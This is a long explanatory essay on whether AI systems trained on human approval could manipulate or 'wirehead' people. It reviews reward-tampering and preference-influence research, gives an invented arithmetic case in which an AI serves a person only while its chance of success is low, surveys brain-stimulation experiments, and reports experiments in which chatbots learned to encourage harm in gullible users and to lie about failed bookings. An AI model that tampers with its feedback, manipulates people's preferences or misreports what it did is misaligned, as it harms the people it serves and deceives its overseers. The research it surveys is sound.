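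*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams to find what an AI could have reason to change. Squares represent the AI's decisions, diamonds represent rewards, circles represent everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. The AI can have reason to change something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

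The running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can correct this mistake by walking past a user. It can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between plus one and minus one. A standard agent's best plan is to set both rewards to plus one and collect everything.

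If the agent avoids the user to keep its faulty reward function, it commits *feedback tampering*, or interfering with the feedback that trains or updates the reward function. When that feedback comes from a person's opinions, changing the person's mind also interferes with it. Everitt and colleagues mention computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". If he is right, and the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content, they already tamper with their reward.

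These diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* affect another. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that it is often unclear which circles and arrows belong in the diagram of a real training setup. One needs numbers to find out whether an AI would gain from altering a person.

### A reward function that changes with the person

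Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person's mind to the standard model. They use θ (theta) for anything that affects the person's judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The reward function becomes R with a subscript θ, because the same event can earn different points when θ is different. The transition rule covers θ as well as the state, so the AI's actions can change how the person judges things.

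In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob now wants never to see them, even if he comes to believe them, but if he did believe them, he would always want to see them. No policy is best by both standards, and they call such a case normatively ambiguous. If Bob scores each step by his preferences at the time, the AI loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory and gains 100 for each later one, so it is ahead from the third onwards.

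Judging whether the AI influenced Bob means comparing him with the Bob who would have existed if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues say that an AI has an incentive to influence someone when all its best policies make that person develop differently from how they would have without it. They also prove that, in simple cases where the person can change only once, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the best long-run average score is higher with the changed person than with the original.

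The theorem applies whether the change is good or bad. If the AI were a music teacher and Bob a child who hates the piano, the same numbers would describe a miserable first lesson followed by years of pleasure. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story about the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Deciding whether the AI has corrupted Bob or educated him requires a judgment from outside the model.

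### An invented example

Suppose an AI looks after one person and scores points for that person's satisfaction. Serving the person well earns 6 points a day. Altering the person's brain loses 5 points on the first day and earns 10 on each later day. With these invented figures, serving is ahead by 18 points to 15 after three days, but altering is ahead by 25 to 24 after four.

| Days planned for | Serving | Altering |
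|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −5 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 18 | 15 |
| 4 | 24 | 25 |
| 10 | 60 | 85 |

An AI will serve the person if it plans up to three days ahead and alter them if it plans four or more. Better service delays the switch. If serving earned 9 points a day, altering would still overtake it on day 16, by 145 points to 144. Altering would never overtake serving at 10 points a day, because the person's ordinary life would then score as high as the altered one. Everitt and colleagues likewise note that an agent already earning the maximum in every state has no reason to tamper.

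Now suppose that the AI's attempt to alter the person sometimes fails, and that its owners then switch it off, so it earns no more points. Over ten days, altering is worth 90 points times the chance of success, minus the 5 lost on the first day. This beats the 60 points from serving the person only if the chance of success exceeds 65/90, or about 72 percent. Over four days, it has to exceed about 97 percent. Planning further ahead lowers the threshold, but never below 60 percent, because 10 points a day times the chance of success has to beat a certain 6.

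An AI with a 50 percent chance of success will therefore serve the person faithfully, however far ahead it plans. If the same AI's chance rises to 90 percent and its goal stays the same, it will operate on the person when planning ten days ahead. It needn't have been hiding anything earlier, because serving was its best option while it was weak. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* similarly argues, without the arithmetic, that systems with little effect on people probably have no incentive to change them, while systems that can easily influence people often do.

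This makes good behaviour in a weak system rather poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. It also suggests that the risk of being caught is an effective safeguard as long as it stays high.

### Whose judgement counts

In the invented example, the altered person judges the altered days. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing the judge.

| Rule | Who scores each step | What Carroll and colleagues find |
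|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | The AI often gains by changing the person |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influence is even more tempting |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Old wishes can become locked in, and the AI may still have reason to change the person |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help the person improve on that path, and some bad influence remains |
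| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but the AI mustn't change how they develop | Doing nothing is often the only permitted plan |
| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, with the AI ignoring all later steps | Quick tricks still pay, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the version, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
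| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Doing nothing is often the only permitted plan |

Existing systems seem to use some of the worst rules. Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement count clicks as they happen, which resembles real-time reward. Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because the judge has already read the answer and may have been influenced by it. Under that rule, the AI has an incentive to turn Bob into a believer even if it plans only one step ahead.

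The comparison is loose, though, because Carroll and colleagues also list the same chatbot training under myopic reward and say that all these matches depend on simplifications.

Their example of Alice is closer to wireheading. She asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content about it. The earlier Alice might have been horrified, but the final-reward rule doesn't take her preferences into account.

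Shortening an AI's planning horizon can prevent slow manipulation, as in the invented example, where an AI that plans three days ahead behaves well. But it also encourages manipulation that works quickly. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will always choose it, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

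ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, is the most cautious of the eight. It lets the AI influence a person only if every version of that person, before and after the influence, would prefer the result to what would have happened without the AI. This rules out making Bob a believer, but when the versions disagree strongly, it also rules out nearly all other influence.

Each of these failures comes from a tiny made-up case in which the AI knows the person's preferences perfectly. These cases show that no rule on the list is safe everywhere, but not how often each rule would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help their friends in acceptable ways without a theory of which of a friend's selves to please.

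### Judging by present wishes

Suppose the invented example is scored by the person's original wishes, and the altered days have no value. Altering the person then totals minus 5 points over any time horizon, and serving them scores higher from the first day.

Hibbard proposed a detailed version of this remedy. The AI learns a model of the world and everyone in it. To assess a possible future, it takes its model of a person as they are today and has that model explore a simulation of the future and score it from 0 to 1. The future person's opinions don't affect the score, so the AI gains nothing by changing them. Someone who saw her future self wired up and smiling would presumably give that future a low score. Hibbard also counts only people who exist now, so that the AI has no motive to create new ones who are easier to please.

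In practice, the AI would have to observe everybody closely enough to predict their opinions, which Hibbard admits is very intrusive. He also says that nobody could compute his equations exactly with the resources of this universe, so any real system would have to approximate them. A future might also look better on a short tour than it would be to live in, which would give the AI a new proxy to exploit.

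Even a perfect version can push people away from the wishes it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man they call Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he knows it might not make him happy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, which loses 10 points per step by his later judgement. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. It may go on encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

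Hibbard recognized that serving fixed wishes becomes a problem over time. He asks whether we would want our world run by the prejudices of past centuries, and he expects that people would regard AI systems serving "our old values" as a catastrophe. So his AI periodically relearns human values. It doesn't plan around these updates, because they are part of its definition rather than actions it chooses. But at each update it learns people's values as they are at that time, including any changes it has caused since the last one. Carroll and colleagues see the same problem with periodic retraining, since a person whose preferences have become locked in may just ask for more of the same.

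### Cutting the causal path

Everitt and colleagues try to remove the AI's incentive to tamper with the reward function. If the causal diagram has no path from the AI's decisions through the reward function to the reward, the AI has no such incentive, however capable it becomes.

One way to achieve this is to have the AI score every future with the reward function it has today. On the grid, an agent that does this and also foresees changes to its reward function avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks to protect its present goal. An agent that plans as if its reward function would never change doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles. It accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

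Another method treats what the person wants as a fixed but hidden fact, and the person's feedback as evidence about it. Corrupting the feedback wouldn't change what the person wants, so the AI has no reason to do it. But the designers have to specify how feedback relates to what the person wants, because the AI never observes the wants themselves and so can't check. A common assumption is that the person giving feedback is roughly rational, which is false if the AI has drugged them. The AI might also interrogate people by force to get better evidence.

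In a related method, the AI considers what feedback the person would have given if it had followed some harmless policy chosen in advance. This avoids relying on a drugged person's answers. But the AI may ignore a genuine correction if the person wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy.

The guarantees depend on several assumptions. The hardest to apply to human wireheading is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the AI's own actions. Although a file on the AI's computer might meet this condition, a person's wishes can't, because they also guide what the person does. For example, an AI whose goal is a tidy house has a reason to make its owner lose interest in carpentry, because carpentry makes a mess, even if the owner's opinion no longer affects the AI's score.

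A more basic difficulty arises when the goal is human happiness, because the person's brain is then part of the outcome the AI is supposed to improve. Its designers wanted its actions to affect the reward through the brain. Treating someone's depression and implanting an electrode both follow that path, so cutting it would stop both. Everitt and colleagues say that their methods prevent tampering but leave open how to specify a good reward function, and wireheading people is largely a problem of specifying that function.

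### Limiting how far preferences may shift

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that an AI could not plausibly leave people's preferences untouched, because preferences are always changing and tools and conversations help to form them. The paper proposes letting the AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within certain limits.

The most relevant limit is called bounded influence. It caps the distance between the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and those under a baseline policy, both at any single step and summed over the whole period. Turning someone overnight into a person who wants only the wire would exceed any sensible cap.

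Kanwal and Tran intend the single-step cap to limit how fast a person changes, but their formula limits how far the person is from the baseline at each moment, so an AI could make the full permitted change on the first day. The formula also compares averages, which may not move if the AI is equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes.

They leave the size of the caps, the measure of distance and the baseline open, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal. They suggest that it might be minimal intervention for some systems, but a human tutor for a teaching system. They concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly for a person with an addiction, whose preferences may need to change a lot. A cap loose enough to let an AI help someone recover from an addiction might also let it cause an addiction.

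Their other limits don't fill this gap very well. One requires that the person's short-term wants and deeper values not conflict too much, but a person who wants only the electrode's stimulation has no such conflict. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, endorse what happened, which a wireheaded person would gladly do. A rule against making people's factual beliefs less accurate wouldn't stop an AI that was honest with the person about the electrode. Kanwal and Tran's last principle, that an AI unsure of what someone wants should keep that person's options open, does count against wireheading, but it weakens as the AI becomes more confident.

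### Asking what people would want on reflection

Another approach is to serve the wishes people would have if they knew more and thought more carefully, rather than the wishes they have now or will have later. Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. Carroll and colleagues class it as privileged reward, along with methods that correct for people's cognitive biases.

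Using a person's ideal wishes as the standard has advantages over using their present wishes. An ideal version of Charlie could see that his thinking was unhealthy, and an ideal version of Bob presumably wouldn't believe the conspiracy theories. If the AI works out these ideal wishes without first changing the person, wireheading that person doesn't change the standard.

It is hard to decide what counts as an improvement. Even giving someone more information can steer them, because the order in which they learn things can affect what they conclude, and the AI would choose that order. Demski and Garrabrant compare a very capable AI that tries to help a human with an adult who tries to help a toddler. By asking the right questions, the adult can make the toddler seem to want almost anything. Carroll and colleagues add that we may aspire to a version of ourselves that nobody can reach, which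 makes it hard to check the AI's answer against a real person.

The ideal person might also choose wireheading. If hedonism is true, and careful thinkers would come to see this, the remedy implies that wireheading is the right choice. Its supporters could accept that result, but they couldn't then offer the remedy as protection against wireheading.

### Whether trained systems aim at reward

The models show what would earn an AI the most reward, but not that a trained AI would want reward. Alex Turner made this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). During training, an algorithm uses reward to adjust the system, strengthening whatever led to a rewarded action. The finished system has the habits and aims that this process strengthened, and a desire for reward need not be one of them. A child whose parents praise her for reading may grow up to love books and care little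 about praise. Similarly, an AI trained on approval might come to care about being useful, and would then have no reason to rewire the people who judge it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes the opposite view. It holds that a trained agent keeps trying to maximise the rewards its training led it to expect, even if none come. A simple agent may only link reward with doing what people ask, but a cleverer one may work out where reward comes from. The paper compares the cleverer agent to a grizzly bear that discovers the source of the fish and loses interest in its trainer's games. However, the comparison relies on an assumption that Turner disputes. A bear wants fish before anyone trains it, but an AI does not start out wanting reward, and the disagreement is about whether training makes it do so.

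An AI can also learn to influence people without having reward as a goal. If a chatbot sometimes flatters people, and flattered people give it higher ratings, training will make it flatter more, whatever its goals are. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender system has to learn implicitly how its users change, because those changes affect future clicks. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to exploit opportunities for influence, and remark that agents often become competent at something before they understand it.

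This reply works for influence that the AI tries out during training. It doesn't extend easily to electrodes, because chatbots don't implant them during training, and training can't strengthen a behavior that never occurs. The same goes for manipulation that takes more steps than a training session allows. For training on flattery to lead an AI to implant electrodes, the AI would have to learn something general, such as "get high ratings by any available means", and Turner's argument gives a reason to doubt that it would.

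But his objection doesn't apply to the drug example. The AI there wants to satisfy people's preferences, not to get reward, and the drug makes people easy to satisfy. If training on approval produces an AI that sincerely wants people to be satisfied, the arithmetic of the invented example still applies, with satisfaction in place of points. To avoid that result, the AI would also have to care about what people want before it changes them, including their wish to be left as they are.

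## What brain stimulation has done to animals and patients

In the invented example, altering a person's brain worked. The evidence on whether it could work in practice comes from neuroscience and goes back to experiments on rats in Montreal in the early 1950s.

### Rats with a lever

James Olds was a psychologist with little experience of brain surgery. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), he meant to put an electrode in a rat's midbrain but put it much too far forward. He let the rat wander over a table top and switched on the current from time to time. If he did this while the rat was in one corner, it kept returning there, and he could change its favourite spot by switching on the current somewhere else. The rat died before he had finished, and nobody recovered its brain, so an X-ray is the only record of where the electrode was.

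His colleague Peter Milner then built a box with a lever that let a rat stimulate itself. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner reported that rats would press the lever with no reward except the current. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the rats pressed about as often as they would for natural rewards. Olds and Milner inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself.

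*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives figures from the next few years. With the current off, a rat stepped on the pedal by accident about 25 times in the first hour and at most five times an hour after that. When the current was rewarding, the rat pressed at least 200 times an hour, and with the best electrode positions up to 7,000 times, or about twice a second. Olds's group also tried to sample the midbrain and forebrain at random with 76 electrodes. Rats worked to get current from 36 of them and avoided current from only 11.

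The rats' behavior was more than a compulsive habit of pressing. Olds trained hungry rats to run through a maze to a pedal that delivered brain stimulation. Their first run of the day, before they had received any stimulation, took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to get from one lever to the other. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks to their feet for brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours endured for food.

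An AI would have little use for a wire that stopped working after a month, so it matters whether animals develop tolerance to stimulation, as drug users do when they need larger doses. Olds's rats mostly didn't. Rats given an hour a day at the lever pressed at the same rate for months. When the lever was available around the clock, the result depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, thirst and sex, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Another rat, with an electrode further forward, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the whole day, apparently because it had had enough.

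Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, let one rat press a lever to stimulate its brain at any time for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute over the whole period, or about 42,000 a day, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test.

### Whether the rats starved

Some starving rats chose brain stimulation over food, but only under particular conditions. Popular accounts often say more broadly that the rats pressed the lever until they starved.

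*The self-deprivation phenomenon* (Rossi and Stutz, 1978) describes two experiments, both reported in 1965, in which some rats chose electrical brain stimulation over food. Spies made hungry rats choose between food and current. Rats with electrodes in the side of the hypothalamus preferred the current even during long periods without food, while rats with electrodes elsewhere did not. Routtenberg and Lindy found self-starvation in rats that could press freely for food or current.

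Rossi and Stutz then ran their own test on 16 rats. For half an hour a day, each rat had one lever for current and another for water, and it got no water at any other time. Over four days, eight rats almost completely neglected the water. In a later test with food pellets in place of water, the same eight neglected the food. The other eight pressed both levers at a steady rate. Seven of the eight rats that neglected water and food had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and none of the other rats did.

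Rossi and Stutz tested whether the current had taken away the rats' appetite. They had recorded when each rat stimulated itself. After disconnecting the current lever and waiting for the rats to return to a steady rate of eating or drinking, they played the same pattern of stimulation back into each rat's brain. The rats kept pressing for food and water. They had gone without earlier because they preferred the current lever during the only half hour when they could eat or drink.

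Valenstein and Beer's rat must have found time to drink during its 20 days of access to stimulation, because a rat can't live that long without water. Longer access may therefore be less dangerous than a short session. Rats also don't always prefer stimulation to food. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) offered rats a choice between stimulation and sugar pellets, and the rats either preferred the sugar or showed no preference.

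Animals differ in how they respond to stimulation, even when it acts directly on the cells that release dopamine. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* describes mice whose dopamine neurons researchers had made sensitive to light. The mice could trigger a laser in their own brains, and the researchers later paired every third laser pulse with a shock to the feet. Some mice kept triggering the laser, while others quickly cut back.

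*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* claims to refute the idea that this kind of stimulation is incompatible with health. Researchers stimulated the medial forebrain bundle in rats continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight, stabilised within one to three weeks, and then gained weight with the current still on. The result agrees with Rossi and Stutz's playback test. It doesn't contradict the self-starvation studies, because these rats had no lever and never had to choose between current and food.

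A person with a button might neglect everything else to press it. An AI that needed people alive could avoid this by controlling the current itself, and if people respond as the rats did, they might go on eating.

### Robert Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in the brains of psychiatric patients in the 1950s. In 1963 his group published an experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The researchers labelled each electrode "rewarding" or "aversive" and gave him a lever and a button to operate them. They kept changing which electrode each control activated and how strong the current was.

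*When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* uses this experiment as a clear example of mind control. The experiment's design came from studies in which researchers used electric current to predictably control the behaviour of rats, cats, dogs, goats, monkeys and dolphins. Heath's group was testing whether the same method would control a man.

In Heath's most notorious experiment, in 1972, he and Charles Moan tried to make a gay man heterosexual. They stimulated the man's septal area, the region named in Olds and Milner's title, and arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute. When the man, known as patient B-19, controlled the current himself, he pressed the button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers took the device away. The purpose was abusive, since the man had no illness that the treatment could cure. The purpose also weakens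 the evidence, because Heath had an interest in reporting that the electrodes produced pleasure, and a psychiatric patient had reasons to tell him what he wanted to hear.

Other doctors stimulated the same area to treat pain, with less dramatic results. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reviews several of these studies. In 1967 Gol treated six patients with severe pain, and only one got satisfactory relief. That patient, who had cancer in the spine and hip, felt no pain and was comfortable during stimulation. The others felt some comfort but could still perceive the pain. The relief lasted several hours to a day after the current stopped. Schvarcz partly relieved pain in 12 of 19 patients and found that stronger current brought well-being and relaxation. Tasker reported flushing, tingling and nausea.

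The well-being and relaxation that pain patients felt during septal stimulation are much milder than the ecstasy that kills the addict in Niven's story. If septal stimulation reliably produced overwhelming pleasure, these patients should have felt it.

### A woman with a dial

The human case closest to that of the rats came about by accident. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had treated her pain by implanting an electrode in her right thalamus, a region deep in the brain that relays sensation. She had been in pain for more than a decade, according to Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant*. She could adjust the current herself.

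Soon after the operation she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. The doctors reported that the pleasure was greatest with continuous current at 75 percent of the maximum, often with short bursts at full strength (quoted in Mind Hacks, *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants*, 2008). She became strongly aroused but didn't reach orgasm.

At her worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to increase the current. Sometimes she begged her family to limit her access, but soon demanded the device back. In later years she also had anxiety attacks and long periods when she did almost nothing. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

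Her case shows that an electrode can take over much of a person's life, even when nobody intended it to. It is less clear whether she enjoyed the result. She kept reaching for the dial and asked her family to take it away, and someone in perfect bliss would have no reason to do either. She behaved more like someone who was always close to getting something she wanted.

### Compulsion without pleasure

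Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist who studies pleasure, spent much of his career on the difference between wanting and liking. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues thought the two always went together and accepted the common view that dopamine produces pleasure. They changed their minds because of their own experiments on rats.

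To separate wanting from liking, a researcher needs a measure of liking that doesn't depend on how hard the animal works. Berridge used facial expressions, because rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. When his group destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help. But they still made the expressions that go with liking sugar when the researchers put it in their mouths.

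*Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review, describes studies in which rats with raised dopamine ran more eagerly towards sweet rewards and ate more of them, but did not reliably show more signs of liking them. Changing dopamine therefore alters how much an animal wants something but has little effect on how much it enjoys it.

Olds had already found, consistent with this account, that stimulation at some points in the hypothalamus made rats eat more, and that rats usually pressed very fast for current at those same points. This puzzled psychologists who thought of reward as the relief of a drive such as hunger, because here the reward seemed to make the animal hungrier. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein later tested whether such stimulation made food taste better. The rats ate more during stimulation, but their facial expressions showed no sign that they liked the food more.

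After the first shock, Olds's rats sniffed in every corner and handled whatever was in their path until they found the pedal again. *Seeking motivation and reward* explains that researchers first thought such stimulation caused pleasure because animals worked for it. They later noticed that it also makes animals explore, sniff and work harder for other rewards, so many now interpret it as activating a seeking drive. This interpretation fits the rats' searching, and it implies that the lever presses early researchers used as a proxy for pleasure reflected seeking instead.

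Edmund Rolls, another neuroscientist, is less convinced that wanting and liking are separate. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he calls the dissociation "apparent" and argues that it is efficient for genes to specify each reward only once, so that the same specification makes the animal both seek the reward and enjoy it. This is a sensible explanation of why wanting and liking normally occur together. But an electrode can activate one part of the circuit without another, so stimulation could separate them even if they evolved together.

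It would be too strong to say that electrodes never produce pleasure. Portenoy's patient found the sensations pleasurable, and some of the pain patients felt well. Norgren also mentions a 1936 study in which electrical stimulation made cats purr at three of more than 400 brain sites. All three were in the part of the hypothalamus where Olds later found the fastest pressing in rats. (Cats also purr when they are hurt or frightened, so this is only a hint.)

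The liking systems may also be harder to reach than the wanting systems. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* quotes Berridge and Terry Robinson, who describe the wanting systems as "large and robust" and the liking systems as "smaller and fragile". The hedonic hotspots that Muehlhauser and Helm's genie would activate are therefore hard to target. An AI that placed electrodes imprecisely in people's reward circuits would be more likely to leave them like Portenoy's patient than in bliss.

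### Smiles in the operating theatre

Deep brain stimulation uses permanent electrodes connected to a battery under the skin. Surgeons implant them mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and more rarely for severe psychiatric conditions. In psychiatric patients, the electrodes often go near the reward circuits. Doctors have tried treating severe depression by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle, the same nerve tract that led rats to neglect food when stimulated. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* uses the rat experiments to suggest why this might help.

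The treatment does help many people. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies published from 1999 to January 2014, with 116 patients in total, found that symptoms fell by about 45 percent on average and that 60 percent of patients responded. The patients had a severe illness that other treatments had failed to control, so we can infer little from the figures about what the same current would do to a healthy person.

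Doctors adjust the current while the patient is awake, and some settings change the patient's mood immediately. *Pallidal alpha activity is an electrophysiological biomarker of symptom severity* describes a clinical team that looks for smiling and laughter, or for despair and tears, as a sign that the current has reached the right circuit. These effects are reversible. *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* reports that about two-thirds of the electrode contacts have no notable effect on mood or smiling.

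Haq and colleagues measured smiles, laughter and euphoria during surgery to see whether they predicted recovery. *A Systematic Review of Treatment Outcome Predictors in Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that patients who laughed at a larger share of the stimulation settings tended to do better in the long term, but smiling was unrelated to improvement.

A patient can also be happy with a treatment that hasn't done what it was meant to do. One woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder was very happy with her stimulator even though it hadn't reduced her symptoms, and her doctors had to decide whether that counted as success. It did if happiness is what matters, but if the implant was supposed to free her from her compulsions, it had failed and her satisfaction was hiding that.

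Other patients have asked for more stimulation. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* discusses a 2012 paper on who should set the level of euphoria when doctors can turn it up or down. The paper grew out of the case of a German patient who asked his doctor to raise the current so that he would feel a bit happier. The doctor refused. There was a medical reason for caution, because more current in this region can turn a good mood into mania and lead to reckless decisions. An AI scored on the patient's reported mood would have less reason than the doctor to refuse.

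### Closed loops and ultrasound

Most implants deliver the same current whatever the brain is doing. A closed-loop device measures brain activity and stimulates only when it detects a particular pattern. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported using one to treat a woman with severe depression. They found a pattern of activity in her amygdala that accompanied her worst symptoms and used it to trigger short bursts of current elsewhere in her brain. Her symptoms improved rapidly. The study had only one patient, and finding the pattern and a place to stimulate took days of testing with temporary electrodes.

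The study of pallidal alpha activity looks for a similar signal in obsessive-compulsive disorder, a brain rhythm that tracks how severe a patient's symptoms are. Such a signal could improve treatment and reduce side effects. It would also let an AI keep people happy automatically by correcting each dip in mood before they noticed. But the rhythm is only a proxy, so by Goodhart's law it would become a less reliable measure of how a person feels once an AI optimized for it.

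Focused ultrasound could remove the need for surgery. A device held against the head sends sound waves through the skull to meet at a small target deep in the brain, where they can temporarily change the activity of nerve cells. This is the nearest real thing to Niven's tasp, though it doesn't work from across a room and is hard to aim because every skull bends the sound differently. So far, researchers have reported mood changes that are mild compared with those an electrode can produce.

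### From a few patients to everyone

To wirehead the world's eight billion people with electrodes, an AI would need to operate on about 70 million times as many people as were in all 31 obsessive-compulsive disorder studies combined. Each of those patients needed a surgeon and then someone to find a setting that worked. A superintelligence with its own robots and factories might manage this, but it would struggle with engineering and control more than neuroscience. An AI without robots and factories would do better with drugs, ultrasound or conversation.

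Nobody in these experiments had complete and lasting pleasure. The strongest effects in humans were brief, partial or mixed with anxiety. The best evidence that the effect of stimulation doesn't wear off comes from rats, and their continued pressing may show only that they still wanted the stimulation, not that they enjoyed it.

The lack of evidence for lasting bliss in these studies is only weak evidence against wireheading, because hardly anyone has tried to produce it. Doctors treat euphoria as a side effect and turn the current down when it appears. They also use only a few electrodes, while an AI might use thousands or change the brain's chemistry instead. The studies don't show a biological limit that would make lasting bliss impossible, although brains adapt to many kinds of stimulation and might adapt to this one too.

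Brain stimulation has made rats come back for more, and it did the same to at least one woman, who sometimes begged her family to take the device away. An AI scored only on whether people come back for more would be rewarded for producing this effect.

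## What AI systems do when trained on people's approval

An AI system trained on people's approval might get more of it in ways that leave those people worse off, using only words. The evidence from real systems concerns this earlier step in the scenario, because current systems don't implant electrodes. Researchers have looked for this behavior in simulations and in the records of commercial chatbots.

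### Simulated users

A recommender system chooses which video, article or post a person sees next, and its owners usually score it on clicks or viewing time. It can raise that score by learning what people like, or by changing their tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. Deliberately shifting the public's tastes to test this would be hard to justify, so researchers built simulated users whose tastes change with what they see.

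In simulations that Micah Carroll and colleagues ran in 2022, recommenders trained on engagement shifted their users' tastes. Penalising the recommenders for shifting tastes too far reduced the effect while keeping users engaged. In 2023, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans reported that a simulated news recommender learned to polarise its users early on, because polarised users clicked more reliably afterwards.

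The researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users' tastes change, so the simulations show that a recommender will exploit pliable users, but they don't show how pliable real people are. Click records don't help much with that question. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a list of someone's choices looks the same whether the choices reflect real values or addiction, so a system that learns only from the list can't tell a fascinated user from a compulsive one.

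Developers have mostly trained chatbots on feedback from paid annotators, but feedback from ordinary users is free and far more plentiful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains directly on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users, talking with the chatbot for a turn or two and giving it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained the chatbot towards the behavior that had earned a thumbs up, and repeated the cycle.

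In the therapy conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave a thumbs up if the chatbot supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In the booking conversations, the tool for buying tickets failed. Users disliked hearing about the error but couldn't see whether the booking had gone through, and the chatbot learned to tell them it had. It also learned to agree with even the most extreme opinions of users who asked about politics, and to leave out the drawbacks when users were wavering over something risky. It learned these behaviors in only a few rounds of training.

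These results assume that every user gives feedback of this kind, which is hard to believe of people in therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy conversations with only 2 percent of users open to this kind of influence. The background notes for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the notes for the others implied independence. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 percent and kept giving sensible advice to the rest. This happened even when the notes no longer described anyone as gullible, because the chatbot could detect other differences between the two groups.

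A developer using standard tests for flattery and toxic language would probably have passed this chatbot, because it scored the same as the model Williams and colleagues started with.

The researchers also tried to prevent the problem. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved test scores but otherwise did little, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

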